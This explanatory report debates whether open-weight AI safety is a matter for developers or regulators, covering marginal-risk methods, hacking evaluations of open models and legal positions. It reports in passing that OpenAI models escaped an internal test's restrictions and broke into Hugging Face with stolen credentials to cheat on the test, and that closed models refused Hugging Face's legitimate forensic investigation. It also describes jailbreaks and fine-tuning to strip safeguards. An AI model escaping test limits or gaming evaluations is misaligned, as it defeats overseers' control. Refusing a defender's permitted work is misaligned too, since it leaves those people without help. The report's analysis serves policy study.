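# Open-weight AI safety: a technical problem for developers or a question for regulation

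## What an open release changes, and the three positions on its safety

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and modify because its developer has published the numbers that determine how it behaves. Well-known open-weight language models include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's R1. Researchers, small firms and countries can use a capable model for little more than the cost of the computers it runs on. But the developer permanently loses most of its control over how the model is used and modified. In an early dispute over this loss of control, members of the US Congress urged the national security adviser in 2022 to use export controls against the image generator Stable Diffusion. Frazier, Brooks and Patja (2025) discuss the episode in *Ben Brooks on the Rise of Open Source AI*. Brooks had led public policy at the company that made the model.

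### Weights and degrees of openness

The published numbers are the model's *weights*. A language model converts text into numbers and combines these with its weights in a long series of multiplications and additions to predict the most likely next piece of text. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the predictions are good, so the weights contain whatever the model has learned. They are stored as a large file. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes of memory at the original two bytes each, or 405 at one byte each, according to *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025). Copying the file costs almost nothing, whereas the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed survey of the evidence, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

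Most open-weight models are not open source, though people often call them that. An open-source program comes with its source code and a licence that lets anyone use it, change it and pass it on. Most developers that publish weights keep back the training data and code, so outsiders can alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. Some also attach conditions of use, as Meta does for Llama.

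A *closed* model is one whose weights stay with the provider. Some closed models are used only inside the laboratory, others are available only through an app, and others can be called from customers' own software. A few providers even let customers adjust the model on the provider's machines. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, nevertheless classifies models as open or closed by whether their weights are available, and for safety that is the right distinction. A licence is a poor substitute for withholding the weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point to allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it.

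### What a closed provider keeps and a releaser gives up

Every request to a closed model passes through servers that the provider controls, so the provider can monitor for misuse and filter out dangerous requests and answers. It can also check who its customers are, ban some of them, patch the model for everyone at once and, as a last resort, take it offline. Protections like these, which run around the model on the provider's servers, are called *system-level safeguards*. Anthropic used several of them in 2026, after people had used its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the company banned and reported accounts and used what it had found to strengthen its protections.

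A *releaser*, the developer that publishes a model's weights, loses nearly all of these controls on the day of publication. Monitoring stops because a copy running on somebody else's hardware sends no record back. The releaser can publish a filter alongside the model, and a careful company will want it, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that anyone who holds the weights can easily leave it out. There are no accounts to ban. The releaser can still publish a patch, but the old version keeps working in every product whose maker does not replace it.

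Open-weight and closed models differ most sharply in whether the developer can withdraw them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found the new one fawning and prone to encourage self-harm. OpenAI could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it published a few months later, if the same fault had turned up there. Casper and colleagues put that model's downloads at over 3 million a month from Hugging Face, the main public library of models. Hugging Face can take a model down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* regards as a significant barrier to casual misusers, but people who kept a copy can go on using and sharing it. In July 2026 two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large providers to be able to shut a model off. The newsletter writer thezvi remarked in *AI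 #179 Part 2* that open-weight models cannot have such a switch and that the bill in effect exempts them.

An open release also lets users change the model, which closed providers allow only to a limited extent. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on new data. A clinic can use it to adapt a model to medical notes, but someone else can use it to remove the model's refusals to help with crimes. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which even well-intentioned fine-tuning weakened a model's safety training, and standard tests often missed the change.

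Closed models have these weaknesses too. Users get forbidden answers out of them with carefully worded prompts (jailbreaks), and researchers have removed safeguards through the fine-tuning services that some closed providers sell. But a closed provider may notice the misuse and can then respond, while a developer that releases its weights may never learn of it. Many users want open weights because of this lack of oversight. Nobody else sees their data, cuts off their access or switches the model to another version overnight.

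Once a model's weights are published, the only protections that every copy carries are *built-in safeguards*, which are part of the weights themselves. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on biological risk, explains that a software wrapper does not stop someone who can extract the weights from it. *Refusal training* is a built-in safeguard that teaches a model to decline harmful requests but leaves its knowledge in place. Another, *data filtering*, removes dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. *Tamper resistance* is the effort needed to undo a built-in safeguard when one has the weights. *Circumvention cost* is the resources an attacker needs to restore the capability that the safeguard was meant to remove. Casper and colleagues hold that any safeguard gives way with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so the realistic aim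 is to make removal laborious.

### The chain from releaser to user

Several other parties may stand between the releaser and a person who comes to harm. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of an April 2024 workshop with GitHub, maps them under slightly different names. A *modifier* fine-tunes or otherwise alters the model. A *host* offers it for download or runs it for customers. A *deployer* builds it into a product, and a *user* works with the product or the model itself. One organisation can have several of these roles, and their order is not fixed.

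The Partnership's example is sexual imagery of real people made without their consent. The releaser can screen the training data, the releaser and modifier can both add content filters, and a host can remove models tailored to producing such imagery. A deployer can build in detection and a way for victims to report abuse, and social media platforms can limit the imagery's spread. With a closed model, one company often fills most of these roles, which makes it clearer whom to hold accountable but also gives that company a great deal of control.

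Hosts matter because large models need expensive machines. Solaiman and colleagues put the cost of the processors for running Llama 3.1 405B at $200,000 or more and those for DeepSeek v3 at $256,000, not counting servers. Many users therefore go to a company that runs the model for them. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* names Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks among the firms that can do so. Such a host sees the requests and can monitor and filter them much as a closed provider does. This restores part of the control lost when the model was published, but only over users who choose a host that monitors them. A model with 8 billion weights runs on a personal computer, where no one else can see how it is used. A host that only offers downloads has little control over the people who download, because its sanctions depend on logins and so fall mainly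 on those who upload models.

A long chain also makes responsibility harder to assign. If several parties in different countries have modified a model in turn, it is hard to establish who introduced a harmful behaviour. The parties also differ in their incentives, knowledge and control, and Partnership on AI points to studies suggesting that, as a result, no one may take responsibility for addressing misuse. Sparse documentation for developers and users further down the chain can add to the complexity.

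### Why the matter became urgent in 2026

Much of the earlier argument concerned what future models might do, but by 2026 open models had come close to the best closed ones. In February the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the closed models' lead at less than a year. In August Scott Alexander put it at about six months in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. A Mozilla estimate from September, cited in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, put it at just over four months. These figures are not strictly comparable, and Alexander thinks the gap has held steady for years. By any of these estimates, anyone may be able to download, within a year, models as capable as those that only a closed laboratory's customers can use today.

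Washington had a second reason to care because the strongest open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, were Chinese. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese firms of *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* notes that most companies now defending open weights use distillation themselves.

Meanwhile, models had become good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. In July 2026 OpenAI's models got around the restrictions of an internal test and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face. The models were closed, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that the company had permanently deactivated the one responsible. A developer can't do that once it has released a model's weights. But the episode also gave supporters of open release an argument, because when Hugging Face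 investigated the attack, the guardrails on advanced closed models blocked its reverse engineering as an attempted exploit. The company used open-weight models to help with the investigation, CBS News reports. Alexander writes that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. By the end of July the White House was weighing a ban on Chinese open models, and a large group of technology companies had signed a letter against prohibiting open weights.

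### Three positions, three questions

Those who do not want to stop open releases have broadly three answers to the worry.

- The *no-issue position* is that publishing a model's weights adds no serious risk to what people could already do without them.
- The *hands-off position* is that, whatever risk publication adds, this risk should not decide what the law requires of those who publish weights or forbids them to do.
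- The *engineering position* is that publication does add a risk worth reducing, and that reducing it is a technical problem for the releaser to solve.

The three positions are one way of sorting views, not an established taxonomy. In the conversation with Frazier and colleagues, Brooks separates people who would rather nobody developed such models, people who would develop and publish them, and people who would develop them but hesitate to publish. He sorts people by how far they are willing to go, while this report sorts them by what they claim, which makes it easier to see what evidence would count against each claim.

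The no-issue position is about fact and depends on *marginal risk*, the risk a release adds to what people could already do with other models or a library. The hands-off position is about law, and facts alone cannot settle it, because it also depends on whether a rule would work, what burdens it would impose and who would gain power from it. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay by Jeremy Howard of fast.ai, gives an early version of the worry about power. Howard argues that if a few people have full access to a very capable model and everyone else has a restricted service, the imbalance is unsustainable. The engineering position is about who does the safety work, and its weak point is that the work may not succeed.

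The no-issue position gives people a reason to accept the hands-off position, but they can accept the hands-off position without accepting the no-issue one. dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*, a post by a declared supporter of open weights, describes the disagreement as less about whether open weights can create risk than about when such risks justify restricting a release. Alexander goes further and expects criminals with open models to do billions of dollars of damage. He still would not spend political effort on a ban now, because he thinks governments will act quickly after the first serious harm. His judgement is about timing, so it overlaps with the hands-off position but is not quite an example of it.

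The hands-off and engineering positions are compatible. The editors of the Hindustan Times grant that nobody can recall published weights or add guardrails to them afterwards, but they call these risks challenges to be worked out rather than reasons to reject open release. They do not say who should do that work, whereas the engineering position assigns it to the developer releasing the model. Only the no-issue and engineering positions conflict, since a release that adds no serious risk leaves the developer little to engineer.

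The safety of open-weight models can be both a technical problem and a question for regulation, though the two are often treated as opposites. Bridge safety, for example, is an engineering problem that the law also regulates. Some supporters of the engineering position do see it as voluntary good practice. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) appeals to responsible developers to make models that stay safe under foreseeable adversarial pressure. EleutherAI, which itself publishes models, criticises the field in *Deep Ignorance* for mostly trying to retrofit techniques from closed services, and proposes safeguards designed for open models from the start. But the same engineering could be made compulsory. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that companies should have to reduce a model's risks to acceptable levels whether or not they publish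 the weights. The essay on tamper resistance adds that even a good safeguard will be used only if developers adopt it or governments mandate it, and that either route fails if a single capable developer stays out.

### Work, proof and loss

Much of the disagreement is over who should carry "the burden", which can mean three things that may fall on different people. The *burden of work* is building the safeguards. The *burden of proof* is showing that a release is safe or unsafe. The *burden of loss* is paying for harm when it occurs.

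People often assign the burden of proof without saying so. In July 2024 the US Commerce Department found insufficient evidence of marginal risk to support restrictions on model weights, a finding that R Street Institute's *Regulators are misguided in efforts to restrict open-source AI* welcomed. Under that approach, whoever wants a restriction must provide the evidence. Özcan and colleagues would open a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be mitigated, so the releaser must provide the evidence. When evidence is thin, as it usually is for a new model, the Commerce Department's approach lets the release go ahead and theirs holds it back, even if everyone agrees about the facts.

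The table sets out where each position puts the three burdens if one follows its own logic and adds nothing else.

| Position | Work | Proof | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-issue | Nobody has special work to do; ordinary defences suffice | Whoever alleges a serious marginal risk | The person who misuses the model, under existing law |
| Hands-off | Whoever volunteers, at any point in the chain | Whoever proposes a legal restriction | The misuser, or a deployer at fault; not the releaser merely for publishing |
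| Engineering | The releaser | Open: the releaser should test its safeguards, but may owe the results to nobody | Open: the releaser only if some further rule says so |

The gaps in the last row matter because a developer can sincerely accept that safety is its own technical problem and still deny that anyone may demand evidence of success or compensation for failure. An entry in the last column doesn't guarantee that anyone pays, either. If whoever misuses the model is anonymous, abroad or penniless, and no one else in the chain is liable, the victim bears the loss.

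## The claim that open-weight safety is not a real issue

Hardly anyone maintains that an open-weight model can do no harm. The no-issue position is only that the marginal risk of a release is small. The chipmaker Nvidia took this line in July 2026. As Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports, the company granted that people can weaken an open model's safeguards or turn it to cyberattacks, but held that these risks "are not unique to open systems". Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

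- Anyone who wants harmful help can already get it from a search engine, a textbook or another model.
- Open models trail the best closed ones, so the most dangerous abilities appear elsewhere first.
- People also jailbreak closed models, break into them and copy their abilities, so keeping weights private protects less than it seems to.
- Open access helps defenders at least as much as it helps attackers.

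The conclusion is that a release adds little risk, and that anyone who wants limits must prove otherwise.

The premises depend on one another. The fact that open models trail closed ones is reassuring only if people who want to misuse AI can get access to the closed ones anyway. If they can't, a weaker model that never refuses may be more useful to a criminal than a stronger one whose provider monitors how it is used. The demand for proof is a rule for deciding cases in which evidence is missing, and it doesn't follow from the premises.

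On the evidence up to late 2026, the claim that open-weight safety is not a real issue was defensible for the language models of 2024 and 2025. It is much weaker for hacking in 2026, and it has been wrong about sexual imagery since at least 2024.

### Measuring what a release adds

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard method. Its 25 authors include staff of Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, all of which had an interest in open models. The method's six steps draw on computer security, where analysts describe a threat before arguing about its size. One of the paper's examples applies the steps to the use of a model to find software flaws automatically.

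1. *Name the threat.* The analyst says who would do what, and with what resources. Here individual hackers, small groups or states look for flaws they can exploit.
2. *Describe the risk that exists without open models.* Attackers have long had programs that bombard software with odd inputs until something breaks, as well as free toolkits such as Metasploit.
3. *Describe the defences that exist without open models.* Defenders run the same tools on their own systems, layer their protections and pay outsiders who report flaws.
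4. *Look for evidence of marginal risk.* Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had automated the search with an open model. They also doubted that a closed provider could reliably tell a criminal's search from a security tester's.
5. *Ask how easily people can defend against the new risk.* Defenders can add models to their own tools, and they have better access to the systems they protect.
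6. *State the uncertainties and assumptions.* The analysis assumes that defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them. It also assumes that better models will not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

Kapoor and colleagues judged in early 2024 that the marginal risk from automated flaw-finding was low. They also checked seven published studies of misuse against the six steps of their method and found the analysis incomplete in six. They note that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it doesn't show that open models increase the risk. They concluded that research was too thin to characterise the marginal risk of most kinds of misuse, not that the risk was small, so their findings don't establish that open-weight safety is not a real issue. They also say that the method alone can't settle whether to release a model, because it does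 not weigh risks against benefits and misses dangers nobody has thought of.

In the fourth step, an analyst can compare a release with an internet search, with a closed model behind its provider's filters, or with the open models already in circulation. The same release can look harmless by one comparison and worrying by another.

The US government built its policy on this idea. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a July 2024 report by the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), counts a risk as marginal only if it meets three conditions. First, the risk must be greater than that from comparable models whose weights are not widely available. Second, it must be greater than the risk from smaller models and from other technologies, such as search engines. Third, it must add to the risk from weights already in circulation.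 NTIA considered the third condition most relevant to proposals for restricting weights, since nobody can "un-release" a model.

NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It therefore recommended that the government leave existing models alone, collect evidence, track how far open models trail closed ones and stay ready to restrict access. It acknowledged that researchers mostly study models that are already out, so they may prove a model is dangerous only after its release. If critics must prove a danger before the government acts, restrictions will tend to come too late when the critics are right. NTIA's partial remedy was to watch the leading closed models for early warning, since it expected open ones to catch up within months or years.

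Some of the report's evidence was also soon out of date. In 2024 NTIA wrote that no model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. By August 2025 OpenAI was treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as able to meaningfully help novices make known biological threats.

### A developer tests its own release

That same month, OpenAI tested the marginal risk of gpt-oss-120b before deciding whether to publish it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company asked whether an adversary could fine-tune the model to "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. For biology, "High" is the level of help to novices described above.

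*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments on an open-weight model. The researchers acted as an attacker who had technical skill and a seven-figure computing budget but could not have built the model from scratch. They trained the model to stop refusing requests, then rewarded it for solving biology problems with access to a web browser. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to break into a prepared system.

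The modified model scored below o3 on every in-house biology test but one, where it led by one point. OpenAI had rated o3, one of its closed models, below High. The modified model also trailed o3 in hacking. It was generally stronger in biology than the open models of the day, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, though sometimes within the margin of error. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points above a version of DeepSeek R1 with browsing. Wallace and colleagues judged that the model added "minimal marginal risk over existing open-weight models", and OpenAI published it.

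Testing a fine-tuned version of gpt-oss is far better than counting how often the shipped model refuses, because an attacker won't use the shipped version. The test was also strict in some ways. OpenAI used its best internal training techniques, which few attackers could match, and it did not fine-tune the rival models, so it probably overstated gpt-oss's lead over them. But the company set the threshold, ran most of the tests and judged the result itself. The comparison with o3 is also less reassuring than it looks, because a newer closed product had already reached the High threshold in biology. The comparison with other open models depended on what DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba had already chosen to publish.

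Other developers may not report anything comparable. When the Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it gave no results for hacking benchmarks or safeguards. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, downloaded the weights and tested the model on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model about as capable at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers used a public jailbreak. It refused none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit but stated no criminal purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese ones.

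So the American models and GLM-5.2 were not interchangeable for somebody seeking help with biology, which counts against the premise that the same help is available elsewhere. But CAISI scored answers on compliance and detail and did not check whether they were correct. It also tested only prompts and did not modify the weights, so it treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

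### Kimi K3 and the lag

The most informative public test of the premise that open models trail closed ones came a month later. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined the model's hacking abilities and published their first results on 23 July.

The evaluation used two tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs a web page's code. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program up to *arbitrary code execution*, which lets an attacker run anything on the target. The second test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network of about 20 machines.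 An attacker who already has a foothold must complete 32 steps in sequence, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

The results below come from the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), except for the closed models' ExploitBench score and GLM-5.2's count of code executions, which come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

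| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Strongest US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Arbitrary code execution, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached on the network, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | not given | 6 and 7 for the best two |

Kimi K3 was plainly well behind the American models. But the institutes tested the American models with their system-level safeguards off, to measure the most they could do, while the public gets them with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. Because the table compares only abilities, it overstates the difference in what the models will actually do for a malicious user.

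The single complete attack took place on a simulated network with no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a path to the goal that its designers had put there on purpose. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself once somebody gives it initial access. One success in ten attempts gives a rough estimate of reliability, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent one-in-ten chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a run of this length at about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. On a real network, however, nine failed attempts might set off alarms and get the intruder caught.

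Estimates of the lag depend on the test. AISI put it at 4 to 7 months for hacking in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models* gave a lag of 6 to 7 months for hacking. For general ability, Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months since January, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, gives 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on those with private questions, possibly because developers can train towards public tests, deliberately or not. If so, the private figure is the better guide to real ability.

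Kimi K3 did worse at hacking than at most other tasks, and The Decoder suggests distillation as a reason. A White House adviser had accused Moonshot of distilling the model from Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a training set of Fable's answers would contain few examples of advanced hacking. If this is right, the safeguards on closed models are part of the reason open models lag. But this explanation is conjecture and depends on the adviser's allegation, and others would also fit the scores.

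AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as a window in which defenders with access to the strongest closed models can find and repair weaknesses before the same abilities become available without safeguards. How much this helps depends on who has access and how fast they work. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured. A lag of 4 to 7 months would mean that open models match them between August and November. However, AISI warns that past lags do not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

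An open model can lag behind the best model and still be harmful, because harm depends on what the open model itself can do. Epoch AI gave an example in October. When the makers of the Firefox browser repair a flaw, the repair appears in the published code before users receive the update, and an attacker can work backwards from it. GLM 5.3, then the top open model on Epoch AI's hacking index, turned such repairs into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A victim only had to click once. Attackers don't always need a data centre, either. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year or less.

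### Leaks in closed models

Defenders of open release are right that closed models have safety failures too. In June 2026, according to Fortune (2026), the US government received reports that somebody had jailbroken the guardrails against hacking on Anthropic's Fable 5. It stopped distribution of that model and Mythos 5 under export-control rules, and at first asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could show that its own guardrails were robust. OpenAI confirmed that in the break-in at Hugging Face a month later, its model used stolen credentials and previously unknown flaws to look for secret information that would help it cheat on the test.

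Kapoor and colleagues had already warned against assuming that closed releases are intrinsically safer, and asked analysts to examine how good the safeguards on closed models are. A fair comparison should therefore set an open model beside a closed one with imperfect safeguards, and include what happens after those safeguards fail. In June the government could block the distribution of two closed models within weeks of the reports, but it could not do the same for an open model whose weights thousands of people have copied.

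The filters also differ greatly in quality. Just Security recounts CAISI tests in which one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, including hijacking webcams and running romance frauds, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. A determined expert may get past the filters either way, but stronger filters can stop a casual fraudster who gives up after a few refusals, and easy access is most likely to add casual misusers. Closed models do let some harmful requests through, which reduces the marginal risk of an open release but doesn't eliminate it.

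### Attackers and defenders

The last premise is that openness helps defenders at least as much as attackers. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the industry letter against prohibiting open weights, defends a version of this premise, and more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August 2026. It argues that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability to detect, simulate and answer their attacks, and that many teams examining a model will find and fix more weaknesses than one company would. The letter does not fully support the no-issue position, because it concedes that open weights "carry real and distinct risks".

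Hugging Face's investigation of its own break-in is the best case for this claim. The company had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruding agents and wanted AI to reconstruct what they had done. Anthropic's closed models Opus and Fable refused the work, as Fortune (2026) later revealed. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the requests were full of real attack commands, and the guardrails could not tell an investigator from an intruder. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days, without sending the stolen credentials in the log outside the company.

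The episode suggests that a defender is better off if it already has a capable model it can run itself when an emergency begins. Hugging Face drew the same conclusion, but added that this was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. Closed providers could solve part of the problem by exempting vetted investigators from the filters, but the investigators would still have to send confidential data to the provider. The company in this case also had skilled staff and plenty of computing power. A small firm under attack might have neither, and would gain less from the same model.

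Defenders can generally be expected to have an advantage in finding software flaws, because they can search their own code before they ship it and see their systems from the inside. The Firefox result suggests a limit to that advantage. Defenders had already found and repaired those flaws, but the repairs guided the attack, which could succeed until the update reached people's computers. A better model speeds up the search for flaws on both sides but does much less to speed up the delivery of updates, so users remain exposed until the updates arrive.

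Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disputed the premise in a reply that Anthropic published. He agreed with much of the letter and opposed a ban, but thought broad access was at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. His main example was biology, where he argued that a sufficiently capable model might let somebody quickly weaponise a pandemic virus with widely available materials. Defence would take years even in the best case, he said, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up the introduction of Covid vaccines. He wants mandatory testing of both open and closed models before release to settle such questions.

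Amodei offers this as a worry and cites no experiment in which a model gave anyone that ability. NTIA's report gives the usual answer, that an attacker who has a design still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. That answer was stronger in 2024, when models gave little practical help in a laboratory, and it doesn't refute his point about timing. However likely a biological attack is, a vaccine takes far longer to develop, make and distribute than a software patch, and giving the public a better model doesn't shorten most of that work. Both camps have money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and many of the signatories sell chips, hosting or products built on open ones.

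The premise therefore fails as a general claim about open models. It holds in parts of computer security, especially where defenders can fix flaws before anyone attacks. It is doubtful where fixes spread slowly, and nobody has shown that it holds for biology.

### Sexual images

The hardest case for the no-issue position is a harm that is already happening. Kapoor and colleagues also applied their six steps to sexual images made from pictures of people who had not consented. People made such images before today's image generators existed, using Photoshop, and one bot on the messaging service Telegram produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women with earlier software. But open image models let users fine-tune a model to depict a particular person and share the result, so that people without any skill could use it too. Developers of closed image models can enforce guardrails against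 this, while users of open ones easily get around them. Kapoor and colleagues found that the marginal risk was considerable and that plausible defences were difficult. They were also concerned that generated sexual images of children might overwhelm the police resources available to deal with them.

The four premises give the claim little support here. The older tools were a poor substitute. The lag doesn't matter, because many of the models involved run on a phone or a laptop and don't need to be the best available. Closed models can leak, but their developers have some means of refusing requests. Access to an image generator doesn't help the victim defend herself.

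This evidence dates from early 2024 and concerns image models, so it doesn't automatically apply to a language model such as Kimi K3. Someone could accept that open-weight safety is a real issue for image models but deny that it is one for language models. Someone could also reply that the harmful image generators are already out, so the next one changes little. This reply has some merit, since Kapoor and colleagues expect people to go on misusing released models even if later ones have robust safeguards. They put more hope in removing the specially tailored models and the images from the platforms that spread them. But anyone who makes this reply accepts that earlier releases did serious harm, and could use the same reasoning to excuse every later release.

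### The moving baseline

Marginal risk has a general weakness as a test for releases. Each release adds to what people "could already do", so the next developer compares its model with a more dangerous baseline.

Suppose that each new model raises the risk of some harm by 5% over the previous one, and that a regulator would object only to an increase above 10%. Every release would pass, but after ten releases the risk would be about 63% higher than at the start, and after fifteen it would have more than doubled. This could happen without any developer lying or miscalculating, and without anyone approving a 63% increase. The percentages are invented, since nobody has measured such a series, and real increases needn't be small or equal. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were released a month apart, and Kimi K3 scored about a third higher on ExploitBench.

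A developer can correctly answer that its own decision changes little. If nine comparable models are already available, holding back the tenth avoids only the last 5%. But a law or an industry standard covers all ten companies, so its effect is the difference between ten releases and none. The baseline can also fall. If software makers repair the flaws that earlier models exposed, or platforms get better at removing images, an analyst should subtract the improvement, and some of the 63% may disappear. However, someone has to do that work, and the marginal test leaves open who it is.

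NTIA recognized part of the problem. It warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model, even though one of its own conditions compares future releases with past ones. An analyst can avoid the problem by comparing every release with the models available on the same fixed date, or by setting an absolute level of danger that no release may reach, whatever else is on the market. OpenAI first asked whether gpt-oss reached an absolute level of danger, then how it compared with other models. If it had asked only the second question, a more dangerous model could have passed as soon as a competitor published one nearly as dangerous.

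The same reasoning can loosen the safeguards on closed models. After the Hugging Face break-in, David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, wrote that there was "no reason to limit American models" on tasks that Chinese models perform without refusing. If closed providers took that advice, people who misuse AI would get more help from closed models, and the next open release would seem to add less to what they could already do.

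## The claim that safety should not decide how open models are regulated

A person can accept all the evidence about hacking and sexual images and still take the hands-off position. Its supporters say that the law should govern what people do with a model, and that rules on release can't work across borders and would entrench the largest companies. Some add that governments should judge openness by its effects on competition and on users' control of their own tools. Scott Alexander makes a different argument, for waiting.

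Most of these arguments oppose a ban, though few people in the American debate of 2026 openly asked for one. A government could instead require tests before publication, or forbid hosts from carrying models that had failed them, and an argument that works against a ban may not work against those rules.

### Regulating uses instead of models

Jeremy Howard wrote *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* in response to a 2023 white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for developers of the most capable models. Howard replies that a language model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, and nobody can guarantee that such a tool will never cause harm. A model by itself only turns numbers into other numbers, and harm comes when somebody uses it. Howard would have the law treat models as it usually treats other tools, punishing the person who misuses one and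 leaving its maker alone unless the maker was negligent.

He would still regulate high-risk applications such as medicine, require people to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and secure the equipment that a criminal would need. He writes that if a benchtop DNA printer could produce a dangerous pathogen, securing every such printer would be a big job, but much smaller than restricting all the world's computers.

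Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, explain better than Howard does why developers are often the wrong people to prevent misuse. Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudster uses emails to lure people to a malicious page or attachment. The email itself may contain only an urgent deadline and a link, and the model has no access to the page behind the link. A model could therefore avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Similarly, someone planning a biological attack would mostly ask about ordinary laboratory work, and a propagandist can ask for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put most defences where attackers use a model's output. Mail scanners and blacklists of dangerous links, for example, stop phishing emails whether a person or a model wrote them.

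Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so models should refuse to make them. They first listed sexual images of adults who had not consented as another exception, then withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person consented. A developer can still block all nudity, which restricts users much less than blocking all emails, but they expect such a block to be enforceable mainly in closed models. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, objects to their sweeping title and holds that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it, which Narayanan and Kapoor already accept by allowing exceptions.

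Howard goes further than they do, arguing that developing a model cannot be a harmful activity because models cannot cause harm without being used. The break-in at Hugging Face counts against this, since OpenAI's models attacked another company during an internal test. Howard could call the test a use, but then a law on uses would have to cover developers' internal tests, which would make it much like the regulation of development that he opposes.

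His account of how the law treats tools is also incomplete. Governments regulate only the misuse of pens, but they test aircraft and drugs before anyone may sell them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei would model AI regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration. Whether a model is more like a pen or an aircraft depends on how much damage it can do, so the argument from use still requires a judgment about risk.

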